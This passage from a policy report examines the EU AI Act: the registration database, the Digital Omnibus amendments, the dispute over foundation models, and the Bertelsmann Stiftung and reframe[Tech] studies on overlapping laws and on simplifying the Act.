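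Her list of contents, however, goes beyond the lean entries of 2025 by including the system's energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and effects on fundamental rights. An authority that bought a chatbot from an outside supplier may struggle to obtain such figures, and officials who already fear paperwork would have a stronger case against the register.

### Registration after the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while AlgorithmWatch was asking for more registration in Germany, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to abolish the duty to register systems in listed areas that their providers consider not high-risk. Outsiders would have lost their best chance of noticing when a provider had wrongly claimed an exemption. Both the Council and Parliament restored the duty during the negotiations, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted.

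The final regulation keeps the duty because lawmakers considered it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it shortens the entries. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. A parent looking up the software that sorts school applications could still see which exemption the provider relies on, but not the reasoning or whether the product is on sale in Germany. National authorities can still request the provider's full assessment.

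The European Union also postponed the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty to register depends on this classification, so the database will probably contain little before then. Systems meant for public authorities that are on the market or in service before the new date need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. A job centre that starts using a high-risk system in 2027 may therefore not have to register it for another three years.

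## General-purpose AI, overlapping laws and simplification, 2023–2026

In the autumn of 2023 the trilogue stalled over foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that develop them. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that November. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France and Germany also had start-ups building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December the negotiators agreed on binding rules.

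reframe[Tech] does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute. Its later publications do bear on the three governments' argument, because they deal with what happens when an organisation builds on a model that it can neither inspect nor repair.

### Foundation models and the common good

reframe[Tech] announced a study of the training data of foundation models for early 2025, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung published it that September. Its author, Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, reviewed the research, interviewed experts in late 2024 and compared how different groups build their models. She concludes that many of generative AI's faults begin with the data. Developers collect text in bulk from the internet and rarely check it.

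In one of her examples, a legislature has recently changed unemployment law. The old version will appear far more often in the training data than the new one, so the model may give the old one as the answer. A search engine would show several sources, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer in a confident tone, even when the evidence is a joke. A journalist traced Google's advice to cook pizza with glue to one Reddit post more than ten years old. Washington also blames a business model in which companies gain more from size and speed than from careful selection and keep their models largely closed to outside evaluation.

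In the preface, Teresa Staiger of the Bertelsmann Stiftung writes that this worries the foundation because welfare and advice organisations have begun to use these models with people who depend on correct information. The Austrian employment agency's chatbot, for example, steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT.

Washington's three main recommendations are to choose training data deliberately and from varied sources, to let outsiders test models routinely, and to run the data collection like a library, with documented holdings. She addresses them to the people who build models, and none is a proposal to change the AI Act. She writes that foundation models are subject to "neither disclosure mandates nor regulatory oversight", which was no longer true in the EU when the study came out. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish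 a summary of their training data. But it doesn't require them to choose the data well, so most of her criticism stands.

Her findings count against the three governments' position. An advice centre can test its chatbot's answers, but it cannot see which version of a law dominates the training data. If the rules covered only how a model is used, the centre would be responsible for a fault that only the developer can correct. The governments were right that the harm depends on the use, since the same model is fairly harmless when it shortens emails.

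### Hacker's study of overlapping laws

In a 48-page study that reframe[Tech] published in December 2024, Philipp Hacker examined the problem of a single AI system having to comply with several laws at once. He compared the AI Act with the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), its law on online platforms (the Digital Services Act), and the rules for finance, medicine and cars. His main complaint, quoted in heise online's *AI regulation*, is that the Act is "insufficiently coordinated" with these laws.

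reframe[Tech] summarised the conflicts on its website. A platform that adds a chatbot may have to assess much the same risks under both the platform law and the AI Act. Developers lack clear rules on when they may reuse personal data to train generative models. In medicine, where the approval bodies are already short of capacity, contradictory requirements could delay tools that help to diagnose cancer.

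Credit scoring shows how the duties overlap. A bank that develops a model to decide on consumer loans is the provider of a high-risk system, so the Act requires it to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the model. Banking law already requires similar internal controls, and the Act accepts them in place of most of its own. Hacker and colleagues returned to the example in 2025 and pointed out that this exception does not cover the duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. German banking supervisors also require banks to validate such models, so a bank may have to keep two files on one model, with similar content in a different order. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and the supervisors' rules at roughly 90%.

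Hacker proposed extending the shortcut. The European Commission could do much of this through implementing rules, and national supervisors could publish guidelines on how the Act applies in their sector. If the guidelines listed which of the bank's existing documents satisfied which duties, the bank could keep one file and add only what was missing.

The Act already allows companies to combine the risk management it requires with procedures that other EU laws require, which makes the problem somewhat milder than it sounds. But the bank has no assurance that a supervisor will accept the combined version. Guidelines could provide that assurance without changing the law.

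### The interviews of 2025

The Bertelsmann Stiftung then commissioned Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas to look for ways to simplify the Act. Hacker is a professor of law and Costas a professor of management at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), an industry body, supported the work and, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*, "opened its network for the empirical part". Hacker, Kilian and Costas published a White Paper on 30 October 2025 and the full study at the end of November.

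Costas was responsible for the empirical part, which consists of 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The interviews lasted between 38 and 55 minutes, and one respondent answered in writing. The interviewees included SAP, BMW, N26, several small software companies and a few civil society groups. The team chose them for variety, so the interviews can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common each one is. The association helped find participants, which may also have biased the sample towards companies that wanted changes.

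In the White Paper, Hacker and colleagues write that the Act "itself is not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most with overlapping EU laws. This is one of the few findings the project has repeated in its own name. Asena Soydaş writes in reframe[Tech]'s *The AI Act and the Digital Package* (2025) that the greatest obstacle is the Act's poor coordination with existing law.

The interviews include examples of poor coordination between laws. The EU's medical device rules require a manufacturer to produce clinical evidence before its product can carry the CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. The AI Act seems to imply the reverse order. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, a medical software company, said that human oversight was the only "really new" thing in the Act.

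But fifteen interviews cannot establish which obstacle is the greatest. Interviewees also complained about unclear risk classes, late guidance, missing authorities and the number of documents they would have to keep up to date, all of which come from the Act or its introduction. A study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), supports a more modest claim. It found each of the EU's digital laws well targeted individually, but considerable complexity in how they work together.

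### Which proposals reduce a duty

Hacker and colleagues use "simplification" to mean clarifying and disentangling the rules, not deregulation. Some of their proposals fit that definition and others would even add duties, but a few would remove protection.

The simplest clarification the paper proposes is to require "appropriate performance" from high-risk systems where the Act requires appropriate accuracy, so that the developer has to choose a measure that fits the task. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, for example, a program that declares every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases.

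Their proposals on general-purpose models mostly add duties. A small company that builds a program for ranking job applicants on someone else's model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It has to answer for bias and accuracy, but the model's developer has some of the information it needs. Hacker and colleagues note that Parliament's 2023 draft obliged developers to cooperate in such cases, and that negotiators dropped this duty when they wrote the separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must now document their models for companies that build on them, but most open-source models are exempt. For anything more, the small company depends on a contract with a much more powerful developer.

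The paper proposes making cooperation a legal duty, with fines for refusing. Developers would have to hand over technical documentation and information about the training data and known weaknesses, and give access for testing. Only smaller firms would keep the open-source exemption. A developer could still avoid the duty by prohibiting high-risk uses, which might leave the small company without a model.

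Two further proposals would settle who is responsible after someone modifies a model. A company would count as the new provider if the modification took at least a third of the computing power used for the original training. The Commission's guidelines already use this threshold, but they do not bind courts. Developers could deposit the original model in a voluntary repository, so that others could check whether a harmful answer came from the original or from the modification. If a developer did not do this, courts would presume the original was defective until the developer showed otherwise.

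The proposal would also restrict facial recognition after the event, allowing it only for serious crimes. The Act largely bans the police from using it live in public places, but they can film a demonstration and identify the participants a few days later. Like the duty to cooperate, this restriction would make the law stricter, so it is hard to see either as deregulation.

The plan to move AI rules into sector-specific laws is more doubtful. At present the Act applies directly to AI in medical devices, machinery and toys. For cars and aircraft, it only requires lawmakers to take its principles into account when they next update those products' rules. Hacker and colleagues would treat all product laws like those for cars. Lawmakers would have to update each law by August 2028, or the sector it covers would come back under the Act.

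The fallback is a safeguard, but much depends on what counts as an update. The paper predicts that the updates will deal mainly with human oversight, on the view that existing laws cover most of the rest. If that is right, the plan removes duplication. But if a law barely covers biased training data, for example, a minimal update to it would prevent the fallback from taking effect, and the Act's duty on data would be lost.

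Credit scoring and insurance raise the same question. The paper proposes either extending the shortcut for banks or taking both uses off the high-risk list. Extending the shortcut would remove duplication, whereas taking the uses off the list would also remove the applicant's right under the Act to an explanation. Banking supervision would not fully replace that right, because much of it exists to protect banks from bad loans, and a credit agency that is not a bank may not be subject to it at all.

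For employment, the authors want a separate directive on AI at work. They argue that the treaty article behind the AI Act excludes workers' rights, and that a directive on a different legal basis would bring employers and trade unions into the drafting. Hiring software would then come off the Act's high-risk list. The White Paper says that the current rules should stay until the directive "is enacted", but the table at the end of the full study removes employment from the list once the new instrument "is initiated". Because EU directives can take years to negotiate and more to put into national law, the second wording could leave job applicants without the Act's protection long before the directive replaced it.

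The clearest reduction is in deployers' duties. An employer that uses a high-risk system, for example, must monitor it and stop using it if it becomes too risky. The paper proposes deleting these duties where liability law already imposes them. As an example of liability law working well, it cites a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Google over defamatory autocomplete suggestions. But it acknowledges that liability law "lacks a public enforcement apparatus". Someone has to sue, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know how the software ranked her probably won't. An authority could enforce the Act's duties without waiting for her to sue.

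Two smaller proposals also loosen rules. One would end the AI training requirement for purely clerical staff, such as a supermarket employee at an automated checkout. The other would relax data protection so that developers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, could process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to test for bias. There is a good case for this, since a developer can hardly tell whether a program treats minorities worse without knowing who belongs to one.

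### The argument over deadlines

The interviewees disagreed most clearly about the proposal to postpone the high-risk rules. Hacker and colleagues wanted the rules to apply from August 2027, a year late, and to be enforced only from August 2028, because the standards were delayed. Companies estimated they would need at least twelve months to implement a single standard, and about 35 were in preparation. Without standards, a small firm would have to pay for legal opinions that a large one can get from its own lawyers.

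Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, replied that the authorities would lack staff at first and would be lenient anyway. He added that a formal pause would also protect companies that deliberately broke the law. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, which works on digital rights, accused large technology companies of causing delays and then using them to justify postponement. He could accept two years of lenient enforcement, but only for small and medium-sized firms.

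The cost to small firms is real and justifies patience with those that try to comply, but an authority can show that patience without a change in the law. The paper rejects a general exemption for small firms, because a hiring program discriminates just as much when a small firm makes it. It favors free consultations, templates, testing tools and vouchers, but also suggests suspending enforcement for small firms until they have had time to implement the standards, which would amount to a temporary exemption.

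Bering was suspicious of the whole agenda and called simplification "more of a cover for dismantling regulation". He and Kolain gave their interviews before the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, so they were criticising the political direction rather than a particular text. Soydaş wrote her preface to the full study after the Commission's proposal. She shares some of the concern and warns against simplification that weakens trust and institutions. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying with Responsibility* adds that simplification must not create loopholes. Neither text says which of the individual proposals the foundation supports.

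### The Omnibus as adopted

The final Omnibus resembles the study on some points and goes the other way on others.

| Subject | Hacker and colleagues | Final Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | Rules apply from August 2027, enforcement from August 2028 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | All product laws leave the Act's direct scope, with updates due by August 2028 | Only machinery leaves; for the other products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
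| Sensitive data for bias tests | Allowed for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed beyond high-risk systems if strictly necessary |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Brought forward from August to February 2026 | Extra time for systems already on the market |
| AI literacy | Exemption for clerical staff | A weaker duty for all staff |
| Smaller firms | Practical and financial help, perhaps a pause in enforcement | Some existing relief extended to somewhat larger companies |

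The similarities do not show that the study influenced the law. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, less than three weeks after the White Paper and before the full study. Industry had also been asking for a delay, and Bitkom wanted 24 months. The Commission originally planned for the high-risk rules to start once standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these, but the dates will not move if the standards are late again.

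Lawmakers argued longest about the product laws. Germany and Italy supported Parliament's proposal, but many other governments had legal objections, according to MLex's *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws*. MLex also reported that Parliament rejected a compromise. Lawmakers eventually agreed on the exception for machinery, so the medical software companies that had complained about double regulation in the interviews remain directly under the Act.

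The labels were one of the few duties that Hacker and colleagues wanted to bring forward, because people can no longer reliably tell AI-generated images from real ones. The date they proposed was hardly realistic, since it left about three months to pass a law. The final Omnibus also leaves out their two most demanding proposals, a duty for model developers to cooperate and a ban on most retrospective facial recognition.
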